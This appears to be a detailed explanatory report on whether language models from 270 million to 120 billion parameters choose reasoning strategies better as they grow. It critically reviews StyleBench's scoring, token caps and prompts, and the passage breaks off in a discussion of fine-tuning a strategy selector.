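# Does the ability to choose a reasoning strategy emerge with model scale? Evidence from language models of 270 million to 120 billion parameters

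## What does it mean for a model to choose a reasoning strategy, and how is the choice measured?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. It computes each prediction from its parameters, numerical weights set by training on very large collections of writing. A model's size is usually measured by its parameter count, and the models of most interest here range from 270 million to 120 billion parameters.

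The size of a mixture-of-experts model can be counted in two ways, because the model uses only a small part of its weights for any one token. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, for example, has about 80 billion parameters in total but uses only about 3 billion, called active parameters, for each token. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has the same kind of design, so its place in a ranking by size depends heavily on whether the ranking uses total or active parameters.

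People steer a trained model by prompting it, which means writing the text that it continues. A prompt may contain only a question, or it may also include instructions on how to answer or a few solved examples to imitate. Prompting does not change the model's weights, but it can change the results a good deal. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave eight worked examples to PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Without further training, PaLM set a new record on a collection of school mathematics problems, ahead of a model that had received extra training for them.

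Researchers have since proposed many such ways of working towards an answer. This report calls them reasoning strategies, though researchers also use the terms "style", "paradigm" and "pattern". In *StyleBench*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared five strategies on 15 models whose weights anyone can download. No strategy was best in every case, which is why researchers are interested in a model's ability to choose among them.

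### Five strategies on one problem

In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers, using each exactly once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach 24. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues, 2023) uses 8, 6, 4 and 4 as an example and puts the number of possible expressions for any four numbers at nearly 13,000. A model that answers at once writes only a final expression, which may be correct, such as (4 + (8 − 6)) × 4 = 24, or wrong.

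Chain-of-thought means writing out the intermediate steps in ordinary language. Given 4, 4, 6 and 8, a model might subtract 6 from 8 to get 2, add 4 to get 6, and multiply by the remaining 4 to get 24. The steps follow a single sequence, and a bad first step usually ruins the rest. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on hard instances of this game and found that about 60% of its chain-of-thought attempts had already failed after the first step, roughly the first three words.

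In chain-of-draft, the model still reasons step by step but uses at most five words per step, as in "8 − 6 = 2; 4 + 2 = 6; 6 × 4 = 24". *Chain of Draft* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o reached 91% accuracy on school mathematics with this method, using 44 tokens per reply, compared with 95% and 205 tokens with full chain-of-thought. This result depended on showing the model examples of the short steps. Without examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell to 65.5% with chain-of-draft, compared with 90.4% with chain-of-thought.

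*Sketch-of-Thought* (Aytes, Baek and Hwang, 2025) builds a choice of strategy into its method, since a small separate program decides which of three kinds of shorthand the model writes in. For arithmetic, the model writes variables and equations (a = 8 − 6 = 2; b = a + 4 = 6; b × 4 = 24). On this problem the result is hard to tell from chain-of-draft, but the other two kinds of shorthand look different. For a question about the currency used in Seoul, the model links concepts with arrows (Seoul → South Korea → won), and for medical questions it uses medical abbreviations.

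Tree-of-thought adds a control program outside the model, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls a harness. The program prompts the model for possible first moves. The model might return 4 − 4 = 0, which leaves 8, 6 and 0, and 8 − 6 = 2, which leaves 4, 4 and 2. In separate requests, the program prompts the model to rate each position as sure, maybe or impossible. 8, 6 and 0 cannot make 24, so if the model rates that position correctly, the program drops it and requests moves from the other one. Yao and colleagues kept the five best positions at every step, and GPT-4's success rate on the hard games rose from 4% with chain-of-thought to 74%. The method needs many requests per problem.

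In algorithm-of-thought, the model searches for a solution within a single reply, with no outside program tracking the branches. For example, to make 24 from 8, 6, 4 and 4, the model first writes that 4 − 4 leaves 8, 6 and 0, finds no way to reach 24 and goes back. It then tries 8 − 6 = 2 and 4 + 4 = 8, but cannot make 24 from the remaining 8 and 2. It returns to 2, 4 and 4, tries 4 + 2 = 6, and finds 6 × 4 = 24. The model learns this backtracking from examples in the prompt that include failed attempts as well as the successful one.

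Guo and colleagues use these five names, but their prompts differ from the originals. For tree-of-thought, they tell the model to imagine three experts discussing the problem in a single reply, with no control program. For algorithm-of-thought, they ask for a forward analysis followed by a backward check. For chain-of-draft, they ask for a draft that the model then refines "with detailed reasoning", although the examples they supply are terse. Their sample sketch-of-thought prompt applies the equations-and-variables form to a question about where a lizard lives. All five sample prompts, including those for the terse strategies, end with an instruction to show all work. A low tree-of-thought score in StyleBench therefore reflects the three-experts prompt and is only weak evidence about the search that Yao and colleagues ran.

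### Selection and execution

A model can fail because it went about a problem the wrong way, or because it went about it the right way and blundered. Guo and colleagues separate the two with a formula:

p(y | x) = Σₛ π(s | x) · p(y | x, s)

Here x is the problem, y is an answer, and s is one of the available strategies. The term π(s | x) describes strategy selection and is the probability that the selector picks strategy s for problem x. The term p(y | x, s) describes execution and is the probability that the model gives answer y when it uses strategy s on x. Multiplying these two probabilities for each strategy and adding the products (Σₛ) gives p(y | x), the overall probability of answer y.

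If chain-of-thought solves a problem 90% of the time and tree-of-thought solves it 50% of the time, a selector that picks chain-of-thought 70% of the time and tree-of-thought otherwise gives a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78 chance of a right answer. That chance would rise to 0.85 if the selector picked chain-of-thought 87.5% of the time, or if its choices stayed the same and chain-of-thought never failed. Most of the difficulty in interpreting the evidence on model size arises because accuracy figures alone don't show whether the choice of strategy improved or the strategy itself worked better.

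If a model uses the same strategy for every problem, π is 1 for that strategy and 0 for the others, so there is no selection. The strategy that scores highest when used this way is the best fixed strategy, the baseline that a selector must beat.

The choice can be made in several ways. In self-selection, the model that will solve the problem also picks the strategy, without having been trained to pick. A router is a separate component trained to pick for the model. In sketch-of-thought, the router is DistilBERT, a small language model used for classifying text. Aytes and colleagues trained it on 14,200 questions, which GPT-4o had labelled by comparing them with written definitions of the three shorthands. The labels did not depend on whether a shorthand led to a right answer, so the router learned only which one GPT-4o would judge suitable.

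Researchers can also train the model itself to choose. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate examples that pair each problem with a strategy labeled as correct. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same problem several times, and training strengthens the choices whose results score above the group's average. Unlike SFT, GRPO doesn't require anyone to know the right strategy in advance, only a way to score the results.

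The formula assumes that a model has a list of strategies and makes a single choice before it starts work. Models also settle into an approach without being given a list. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) set a puzzle in which two of several variables determine an outcome. A model can test the possible pairs one by one, or go through the observations and eliminate the pairs that each one rules out. A second language model read the solutions and classified the approach, agreeing with human labels on 86% of a test set of 100. This method doesn't require a list of strategies, but the classifier's mistakes carry over into the results. The method also assumes that the written reasoning accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

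### The human precedent

Psychologists studied how people choose strategies before language models could be tested on the same problem. *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) draws on rational metareasoning, an idea from artificial intelligence research of the early 1990s, in which an agent weighs the benefits of thinking against the time and effort it takes. The paper defines the value of using strategy s on a problem as the expected usefulness of the result minus a penalty for the resources used to get it, mainly time. Ideally, the agent picks the strategy with the highest value for each problem.

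People can't know that value before starting a problem, so they have to choose based on features they can perceive in advance, such as the length of a list, and on their experience of how well each strategy worked on similar problems. The choice also has to be quick, because fully weighing the pros and cons of each strategy would often take longer than carrying out the most accurate one.

To test the theory, Lieder and Griffiths taught 100 people two procedures for sorting numbers. Cocktail sort is fast on lists that are short or almost in order, while merge sort works far better on long lists in nearly reverse order. The participants then saw 18 lists and said which procedure they would use for each. On the six lists that favoured merge sort, they chose it about 82% of the time. Because someone who always chose merge sort would have scored 100% on those six, the experiment also included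 twelve lists that favoured cocktail sort. Rival theories, including two in which people only learn the best fixed strategy (the one that does best on average), had predicted that participants would fail to adapt their choices to the lists.

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*. They score a chain of thought by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token. The score mainly concerns how much to reason, a narrower question than which of five strategies to use, but both involve weighing the benefit of reasoning against the computation it requires.

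From here on, "meta-reasoning" means choosing a reasoning strategy. Some researchers instead use the word for checking a finished solution, where the model reads a worked answer, judges whether it is right and locates the faulty step. Success at checking is no evidence of success at choosing, because a model choosing a strategy has only the problem and must commit to a strategy before any work exists.

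### Scoring a selector

Computer scientists call this task algorithm selection. *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection* (Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues, 2014) treats it as a special case of metareasoning. Researchers in that field have had to work out how to grade a selector, which a small invented example can illustrate. Half the problems are type A, half are type B, and the model has two strategies.

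| | Type A solved | Type B solved | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 on everything | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Strategy 2 on everything | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Perfect selection by type | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Selector that is right 80% of the time | 74% | 64% | 69% |

In the last row, the selector uses strategy 1 in 80% of type A cases and strategy 2 in the rest, so it solves 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74% of them. On type B it solves 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64%. The average is 69%, nine points above the best fixed strategy. Perfect selection would add fifteen points, so the selector achieves 60% of the possible gain. This share is lower than the selector's 80% accuracy because choosing at random would also be right half the time but would gain nothing.

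The mix of problems also matters. If 90% of them are type A, using strategy 1 on everything scores 76% and perfect selection scores 79%. The selector that is right 80% of the time scores 73%, which is worse than having no selector. So we can't tell whether selection helped from the fact that a model "picks the right strategy 80% of the time" alone. The share of the possible gain is more informative. *On the Evaluation of (Meta-)solver Approaches*, by Amadini, Gabbrielli and colleagues, discusses similar measures, which grade a selector by how close it comes to the best achievable performance.

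The best achievable score is hard to determine for real problems because they are not labelled A and B. The usual substitute is the score of an oracle, a hypothetical selector that counts a problem as solved if any of the available strategies solved it. This overstates what selection can achieve. Suppose that within each type the two strategies succeed or fail independently of each other. On type A both fail in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of cases, so at least one succeeds in 90%. On type B both fail in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%, so at least one succeeds in 82%. The oracle scores 86%, but a selector that sees only the type cannot exceed 75%. The extra eleven points come from luck, because the oracle picks after the results are in. Measured against the oracle, even perfect selection by type achieves only 58% of the apparent gain, and the selector that scores 69% achieves 35% instead of 60%.

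*Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows the flaw with an extreme case, a collection of identical copies of one randomized program. The copies offer no real choice, but the best of them looks faster than any single one, and this apparent advantage grows with the number of copies. Similarly, in the example, running strategy 1 twice independently on every problem and counting a success if either run succeeds raises the score from 60% to 80% without a second strategy.

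They also measured the effect on real programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true. They ran 21 randomized programs 50 times each on 50 formulas and found that the usual oracle, based on one run per program, overstated the room for improvement by about 15%. They corrected this by having the ideal selector pick, for each formula, the program with the best average over many runs.

Guessing can inflate the oracle's score especially badly on multiple-choice tests. If five strategies guessed blindly and independently on questions with five options, each would score 20%, but the oracle would score 67%.

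Repeated runs do not help when the model gives the same reply every time. Guo and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from the replies, and took one reply per model, strategy and problem. Luck still affects the results, because a slightly different wording of the prompt can change a reply from right to wrong, and a selector cannot predict that. But some of the oracle's surplus may be real. If problems of type A differ in ways that a better selector could detect, the ceiling is above 75%. One run per strategy cannot show how much of the surplus is luck and how much a better selector could gain.

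### Where size comes in

An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted the change by extrapolating from the smaller models. Wei and colleagues applied the term to the benefits of chain-of-thought prompting, and researchers have since disputed how many reported cases of emergence are real.

The claim that strategy choice emerges with size can mean three things. One is that larger models can execute more strategies well, so p(correct | x, s) is reasonably high for more of the strategies on the list. Another is that the best strategy for a given problem changes with model size. The third, the one at issue here, is that larger models choose better, meaning that π puts more of its weight on the strategy that works best for that model on that problem.

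A model's overall accuracy, how often its selector picks the right strategy, and how much choosing adds to accuracy don't always change together. In the invented example, suppose a larger model carries out strategy 2 better, solving 90% of type B problems instead of 70%, while everything else stays the same, including a selector that is right 80% of the time. Overall accuracy rises from 69% to 77%. The best fixed strategy now scores 70% and perfect selection would score 85%, so the selector adds 7 of a possible 15 points, down from 9 with the smaller model.

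Running each strategy on every problem with models of many sizes can support the claims about execution and the best strategy, but not the claim about choosing, because the experimenter assigns the strategies. That claim requires models of several sizes to choose their own strategies. It also requires a separate answer key for each model, because a strategy that is right for a model with 70 billion parameters may be too hard for a model with 3 billion to carry out.

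## Does the best strategy depend on the size of the model?

Guo and colleagues built StyleBench to see how the value of each reasoning strategy changes with the task and the size of the model. In this part of their work, they had all 15 models use each of the five strategies, so no model chose its own. The models come from Google (Gemma), Alibaba (Qwen), Microsoft (Phi), Meta (Llama), OpenAI (GPT-OSS), Mistral and DeepSeek. The researchers sorted them into three groups by total parameter count.

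| Group | Models |
|---|---|
| Small (under 5 billion) | Gemma-270M, Gemma-2B, Qwen-0.5B, Qwen-3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Phi-3-Mini-3.8B |
| Medium (5–15 billion) | Mistral-7B, Qwen-7B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B |
| Large (over 15 billion) | GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen-32B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen-72B, GPT-OSS-120B |

Three of these, the two GPT-OSS models and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is a small Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the written reasoning of its much larger R1.

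The problems come from five sources. AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. GSM8K is a collection of school mathematics word problems. LogiQA tests deduction from a short passage, with four possible answers to each question. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, with five possible answers. The fifth source is the Game of 24.

Every model received 500 prompts for each task under each strategy, for a total of 187,500 replies. Guo and colleagues set the temperature to zero and took one reply per prompt. They capped replies at 2,048 new tokens for AIME and the Game of 24, and at 512 for the other three tasks. A reply that reached the cap was cut off, even if it had not yet given an answer. With 500 problems, chance in which problems are selected can shift a score near 50% by about four points in either direction, so a lead of one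 or two points is weak evidence that a strategy is better.

### The results by task

Larger models scored higher under every strategy, but size helped some strategies much more than others. The two search strategies, tree-of-thought and algorithm-of-thought, helped large models on AIME and the Game of 24, but small and medium models did no better with them than with simpler strategies. In one published example, the puzzle 2, 3, 13, 13, an algorithm-of-thought reply found 13 × 3 − 13 − 2 = 24, while the replies under chain-of-thought, tree-of-thought and chain-of-draft all concluded that the puzzle had no solution.

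On GSM8K, chain-of-thought was the best strategy in all three size groups. Guo and colleagues infer that these problems need a single sequence of steps and that branching only adds overhead. Sketch-of-thought led by a wide margin on LogiQA, which they attribute to its compact notation for relations. On CommonsenseQA, the large models did about equally well under every strategy, presumably because they were mostly recalling facts. Chain-of-draft was rarely the best strategy, but its accuracy rarely collapsed, and Guo and colleagues describe it as comparatively stable across sizes.

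Guo and colleagues also report that small models sometimes settle on an answer too early. In one AIME problem, someone adds up the page numbers of a book, counts one page twice and gets 1,986, and the task is to find that page. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters tried a book of 60 pages, calculated that the repeated page would be number 156, and gave that as its answer even though it was past the end of the book. (The book has 62 pages and the answer is 33.) Small models also ignored formatting instructions, for example by leaving the final answer outside the box that the prompt asked for. Guo and colleagues conclude that small models fail because their reasoning is unreliable, not because they run out of tokens. They base this on AIME and the Game of 24, where small models scored much lower than large ones but did not consistently write more.

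Taken at face value, the StyleBench scores show that the best strategy depends on model size, at least for hard problems with many possible routes. But StyleBench credits a correct answer only if the model reached it within the cap and wrote it in a form that the scoring recognised, and both conditions probably lower the scores of some models and strategies more than others.

### CommonsenseQA scores below the guessing rate

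The clearest sign of a problem is on CommonsenseQA, the easiest task, where the best average for any strategy in the small and medium groups was slightly above 6%, or about 30 right answers in 500. Random guessing among the five options would average 20%, or about 100 right answers, and would very rarely give fewer than 75. Lack of knowledge cannot explain a score this far below chance, but it can be explained by the scoring failing to recognise many of the models' answers.

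Another table in the revised version of the same paper suggests the same thing. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen-7B-Instruct to select strategies, and for comparison they list its CommonsenseQA scores under each fixed strategy, which range from 73.0% with sketch-of-thought to 81.2% with chain-of-draft. If this is the Qwen-7B in the medium group, the average of the four medium models would be above 18% even if the other three got every question wrong. The large group's average also looks odd. The paper gives it only as above 30% with chain-of-thought, while Qwen-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, scores 76.4% with the same strategy.

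The wording of the prompts is a possible cause. The sample question asks where Bob the lizard, who likes warmth and water, probably lives, and the answer is B, a tropical rainforest. But the chain-of-thought prompt describes the model as "a careful math solver" and calls for a "final numerical answer" in the box. A model might box the words "tropical rainforest", box the number 2, or write B without a box. A program that looks for a boxed letter would mark all of these wrong. Larger models may simply be better at guessing which format the scoring program accepts.

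Only the sketch-of-thought prompt includes an instruction to put the letter of the chosen option in the box. With that prompt, the medium group scored 6%, the highest score for any small or medium group. But in the table for Qwen-7B-Instruct, sketch-of-thought comes last on this task. This reversal would be surprising if Guo and colleagues had used the same prompts and scoring for both sets of replies.

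Most of the CommonsenseQA gap probably arises because the small model doesn't give its answers in the format the scorer expects. The gap therefore can't support the paper's conclusion that structured reasoning cannot make up for a small model's lack of capacity. Failure to follow a format is still a weakness that matters to anyone who builds software on a small model.

### Marking errors in the Game of 24

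The appendix compares five models on one Game of 24 puzzle, with the numbers 2, 2, 7 and 10. The paper gives a solution, (10 ÷ 2 + 7) × 2 = 24, yet it marks the reply "no solution" as correct. Qwen 3B gave that reply under four of the five strategies and so receives a success rate of 80%, the highest of any model. If only valid expressions count, its rate is 0%.

| Model | Success rate in the paper | Share of replies with a valid expression |
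|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 80% | 0% |
| Qwen 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 32B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 72B | 60% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20% | 20% |

The summary by strategy also conflicts with the list of individual replies. It reports four successes out of five for both chain-of-thought and algorithm-of-thought, but the list contains only two replies for each, one of which is a mistaken "no solution". In another example, with the numbers 3, 3, 12 and 12, the paper gives (12 ÷ 3) × (3 + 3) as the correct solution, but this uses 3 three times and 12 once. A legal solution is 12 + 12 + 3 − 3. Llama-3-8B answered 12 + 12, so it was closer than the example suggests.

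These errors are in a handful of illustrations, and the 500-prompt runs may have been scored correctly. If the main results were marked the same way, the marking would have favoured models that give up quickly. Qwen 3B does this more than Qwen 72B, so the published figures would understate the advantage of large models on this task.

### Replies that stopped at the cap

Of the 25 replies to the 2, 2, 7, 10 puzzle, 15 contain no final answer. The paper attributes all eleven from Qwen models to an infinite loop, in which the model keeps repeating itself. Qwen 7B did this under every strategy. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable next token, so random variation can't break a loop once it starts.

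GPT-OSS-120B gave no final answer under four strategies, but the descriptions are different here: "stream of consciousness", "chaotic exploration", "endless calculations" and "partial insight". A reasoning model's working would look roughly like this if it were cut off partway. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller of the two models writes more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem on average, about ten times as many as StyleBench allowed.

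OpenAI also measured how the amount of reasoning affects accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B have three reasoning levels, which the user sets in the prompt. On the 2024 AIME, without tools, GPT-OSS-120B scored 56.3% at the low level, 80.4% at medium and 95.8% at high, while GPT-OSS-20B scored 42.1%, 80.0% and 92.1%. Moving from low to high therefore added 40 to 50 points, while the larger model, with more than five times as many parameters, scored 0.4 to 14 points higher than the smaller one at the same level. A cap that stops the reasoning early could easily hide any effect of model size.

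The cap is still only a likely explanation for the missing answers. GPT-OSS-120B had the same 2,048 tokens for AIME, and on the one AIME problem that the appendix examines in detail, it finished under all five strategies and was right under four. The chat format could also be the cause. OpenAI trained both models on a format called harmony, which separates reasoning from the final answer, and describes its proper use as critical. Guo and colleagues applied consistent prompting settings to all their models, and if they left harmony out, the GPT-OSS scores would suffer for a reason unrelated to size or strategy. Running the same prompts again with a higher cap and the right format would settle the question and take little compute.

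The cap can also cut off small models' replies. *Efficient Reasoning for LLMs through Speculative Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B writes chains of thought on GSM8K that average more than four times the length of those from the 32-billion-parameter version, with more redundancy and repeated second thoughts. StyleBench cut GSM8K replies off at 512 tokens. The cap also weakens the argument from token counts, because a model that was repeating itself and one that needed another 10,000 tokens would both have used 2,048.

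Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *Think Less, Code Better*, measured how much of a strategy's failure comes from truncation. They had versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a coding model, write short programs at temperature zero with a cap of 512 tokens, the settings StyleBench used for three of its tasks. In Alibaba's instruction-tuned version with 1.5 billion parameters, asking the model to think step by step lowered the share of working programs from 64.6% to 49.4%. The average reply grew from 227 to 339 tokens, and the share cut off before the program was complete rose from 1.2% to 9.1%. None of the truncated programs worked. Replies that fitted within the cap also got worse, and the researchers estimate that truncation accounts for only about a third of the loss.

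The loss shrank to 0.6 points at 7 billion parameters and became a gain of 2.4 points at 14 billion, though neither difference was statistically significant. So in this family, chain-of-thought did some harm to the small model that was unrelated to the length cap and did not occur in the larger models.

Testing at temperature zero may also misrepresent the reasoning models in the set. DeepSeek recommends running R1 at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) found that temperature had little effect when a model answered without extended reasoning. With extended reasoning, it had a substantial effect, which varied by strategy. At temperatures between 0.4 and 0.7, asking for a chain of thought scored 5 to 8 points lower than just asking the question. A ranking of strategies at temperature zero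 may therefore not hold at the settings people use in practice.

### Search inside a single reply

StyleBench implements tree-of-thought and algorithm-of-thought as single prompts with no control program, so the model must fit any exploration and its answer into one reply.

The program that Yao and colleagues wrote for the Game of 24 works differently, rating every position three times before deciding which to keep. GPT-4 solved 74% of the hard games when the program kept the five best positions at each step, and still solved 45% when it kept only the best one. More attempts alone do not explain the gain, because GPT-4 solved only 49% when the researchers sampled 100 chains of thought for each game and counted the game as solved if any of them was right.

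The three-experts prompt makes replies longer but has none of these mechanisms. On an easy CommonsenseQA question in the paper, about what a person practises by reading a newspaper, chain-of-thought took 1,192 characters to reach the right option and tree-of-thought took 1,912. At a typical four characters per token, the longer reply is about 480 tokens, close to the cap of 512. On a harder question, a discussion of that kind would reach the cap before giving an answer.

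A small model may therefore score poorly with tree-of-thought because it is bad at exploring alternatives, because it is bad at acting out three experts at once, or because its reply was cut off before it finished. The large models' gains on AIME and the Game of 24 are harder to dismiss, because those models worked under the same constraints.

### Size, family and training

The three groups differ in more than size. Two of the five large models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, are mixtures of experts and are large only by total parameter count. According to the model card, GPT-OSS-120B has 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active, and GPT-OSS-20B has 20.9 billion, of which 3.6 billion are active. Counted by active parameters, GPT-OSS-20B would belong to the small group, and GPT-OSS-120B would be near the bottom of the medium group, below Mistral-7B.

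Both are also reasoning models, and the medium group contains none. OpenAI trained them with reinforcement learning to solve problems through long chains of thought. If search strategies work better in the large group, that training may be part of the reason, since it tends to reward backtracking and checking.

Among small models, the maker can matter more than the size. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) lists GSM8K scores of 36.5% for Qwen2-0.5B and 17.7% for Gemma-2B, which is several times larger. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) shows the next generation's Qwen2.5-0.5B beating Gemma2-2.6B on various mathematics and coding tasks. StyleBench's small group mixes Gemma and Qwen models of about these sizes, so replacing one or two of them with models from another family could change the group's average considerably, even if the range of sizes stayed the same.

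Comparisons within a model family avoid this problem and tend to show moderate gains. In *Where Larger Models Excel* (2026), Qwen3-32B outscored Qwen3-8B by 6.43% on average across benchmarks in mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming, and GPT-OSS-120B outscored GPT-OSS-20B by 7.38%. By contrast, the gap between StyleBench's medium and large groups on CommonsenseQA is more than 20 points.

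Even comparing models from the same family does not isolate the effect of size, because training can reverse a strategy's effect in otherwise identical models. Ghoshal and colleagues also tested the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, which had not been tuned to follow instructions. Asking it to think step by step raised its success rate by 13.4 points, but lowered the tuned version's by 15.2 points on the same programming problems. Among the base models, the benefit grew with size, to 16.5 points at 7 billion parameters and 28.7 at 14 billion.

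StyleBench contains five Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the AIME case study follows four of them plus GPT-OSS-120B. The problem asks how many divisors of n² are smaller than n but do not divide n, where n = 2³¹ × 3¹⁹. Of the 2,457 divisors of n², 1,228 are smaller than n. These include 639 of the 640 divisors of n, all except n itself, so the answer is 1,228 − 639 = 589. Subtracting all 640 by mistake gives 588.

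Ten of the 25 replies gave the correct answer, 589, and ten gave 588. Qwen 72B was right under three strategies, Qwen 7B under two and Qwen 3B under only tree-of-thought, while Qwen 32B answered 588 under every strategy. The replies that gave 588 had probably found the right method and then made an off-by-one error. One problem can't establish a trend.

### Which results hold up

Good evidence from outside StyleBench supports the finding that search mainly helps large models. In *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran an actual tree search with Meta's Llama models, so their comparison doesn't use the three-experts prompt or mix model families. They tested the models on the Game of 24 and on Knights and Knaves, puzzles in which the solver must work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. In the table, the same model proposes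 and rates the steps.

| Task and model | Answering at once | Chain-of-thought | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, 8 billion parameters | 2.3% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Game of 24, 70 billion parameters | 3.5% | 10.4% | 33.8% |
| Knights and Knaves, 8 billion | 17.6% | 17.7% | 20.5% |
| Knights and Knaves, 70 billion | 39.9% | 40.4% | 52.0% |

Chen and colleagues also examined why size helped by giving the two jobs to different models. When the large model proposed moves in the Game of 24 and the small one rated them, the success rate stayed at 33.4%. With the jobs reversed, it was 1.9%. The small model could recognise promising positions nearly as well as the large one, but it seldom proposed moves that led to them. When it had to merge its three equations into a final expression, it often copied an example from the prompt instead.

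The best strategy for the Game of 24 therefore changes with size, from answering immediately in the small Llama to tree search in the large one. The large model executes the search better because it proposes better steps to explore. On Knights and Knaves, where each step offers far fewer options, search helped both models, though the larger one gained more. The size at which search becomes worthwhile evidently depends on the puzzle, so StyleBench's boundary at 15 billion parameters is not a general threshold.

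Sketch-of-thought's lead on LogiQA is more doubtful. Qwen-7B-Instruct scored 51.8% with sketch-of-thought, 47.8% with chain-of-draft, 40.0% with chain-of-thought, 32.8% with tree-of-thought and 29.4% with algorithm-of-thought. But in the sample prompts, only the two leading strategies come with solved examples, three for sketch-of-thought and 23 for chain-of-draft. The two lowest-scoring strategies are also the wordiest, and the task had a cap of 512 tokens. Algorithm-of-thought scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Compact notation may well suit logical deduction, but the same ranking would also appear if the examples taught the model how to present its answer and the cap penalized long responses.

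Chain-of-thought plausibly leads on GSM8K, but its lead is too small to matter in a capable model. Qwen-7B-Instruct scored between 89.8% and 92.8% under all five strategies, with chain-of-draft 0.4 points ahead of chain-of-thought.

The claim that chain-of-draft holds up well in small models conflicts with the results of Xu and colleagues, who invented the method. On GSM8K, GPT-4o scored about four points lower with their five-word steps than with chain-of-thought. Small models lost much more: Qwen2.5-3B dropped from 59.1% to 43.1%, Llama-3.2-3B from 70.7% to 52.5%, and their own 2.3-billion-parameter model from 77.7% to 50.9%. The two studies probably measured different things. StyleBench's prompt asks for a draft followed by a detailed refinement, and in the newspaper example the chain-of-draft reply was only 16% shorter than the chain-of-thought one, whereas GPT-4o's replies in Xu and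 colleagues' study were almost 80% shorter. StyleBench's result may be right about drafting and refining, but it gives no reason to expect that small models can reason well in five-word steps.

The fixed-strategy results also suggest that the choice of strategy often matters less as models improve. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) found this in a different kind of task, text classification. Gemma-3-4B scored 63.05 when it answered directly but only 43.34 with tree-of-thought, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored between 88.29 and 90.38 with every strategy. The pattern does not hold for every task, since tree search tripled the large Llama's score on the Game of 24. Strategies with similar average scores can also fail on different problems. A good selector could gain more when those failures overlap less, so average scores alone do not show how much it could help.

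## What did the 270-million-to-120-billion study show about choosing?

In the first version of StyleBench, from September 2025, Guo and colleagues concluded that the capacity for meta-reasoning about strategy selection seems to "emerge primarily with increased model size". They tested 15 models, but their comparison across sizes covered only fixed strategies. The one selection experiment with published results used a single model, Qwen-7B, so the study didn't compare how well models of different sizes choose.

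In the appendix, Guo and colleagues write that they fine-tuned models "from each scale category", but they report results only for Qwen-7B. Results for the other models would have been the study's most direct evidence. Without them, the claim about size rests on one medium-sized model that chose badly after fine-tuning, and on large models performing better when the researchers chose the strategy for them.

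### Training Qwen-7B to choose

Guo and colleagues labelled each of 3,000 problems with the strategy that had produced the shortest correct answer, then used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen-7B to predict the label from the problem alone. Chain-of-draft made up 58.28% of the labels and tree-of-thought 4.49%. Of 300 predictions collected from the trained model, 242 (80.67%) were chain-of-draft, 44 (14.67%) were tree-of-thought and 11 (3.67%) were sketch-of-thought.

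The labels were a poor guide to which strategy is most likely to work, because when at least one strategy solved a problem, the label went to the one with the shortest correct reply. On GSM8K, Qwen-7B-Instruct fails on between 7.2% and 10.2% of the problems under each of the five strategies. Those failure rates add up to 41.4%, so at least 58.6% of the problems are solved by all five, even if no two strategies fail on the same problem. For the problems that all five solve, the label depends only on the length of the replies.

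Ties cause similar trouble for routers that choose between models instead of strategies. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Tie*, point out that when several models answer a question correctly, a label naming only one of them treats the rest as wrong choices. The router then can't distinguish a model that is good at such questions from one that got lucky. To fix this, they group similar questions and count how many each model solves in each group. The new label divides credit only among the models that answered the question correctly, with more for those that did well on the whole group. Applied to StyleBench, this method would give each of the five strategies partial credit for a problem they all solved.

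Near-ties are also a problem for selectors that predict scores instead of labels. *When Routing Collapses* (Lai and Ye, 2026) argues that some routers default to one option because of a mismatch between predicting scores and making decisions. If two options have almost the same score, a small prediction error can reverse their order. Qwen-7B-Instruct's five strategies score between 23.2% and 25.6% on AIME, so a selector would need very accurate predictions to rank them correctly.

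### From common label to constant choice

SFT can turn a common label into a nearly constant choice. The selector's training minimises

−E[log π(s*(x) | x)]

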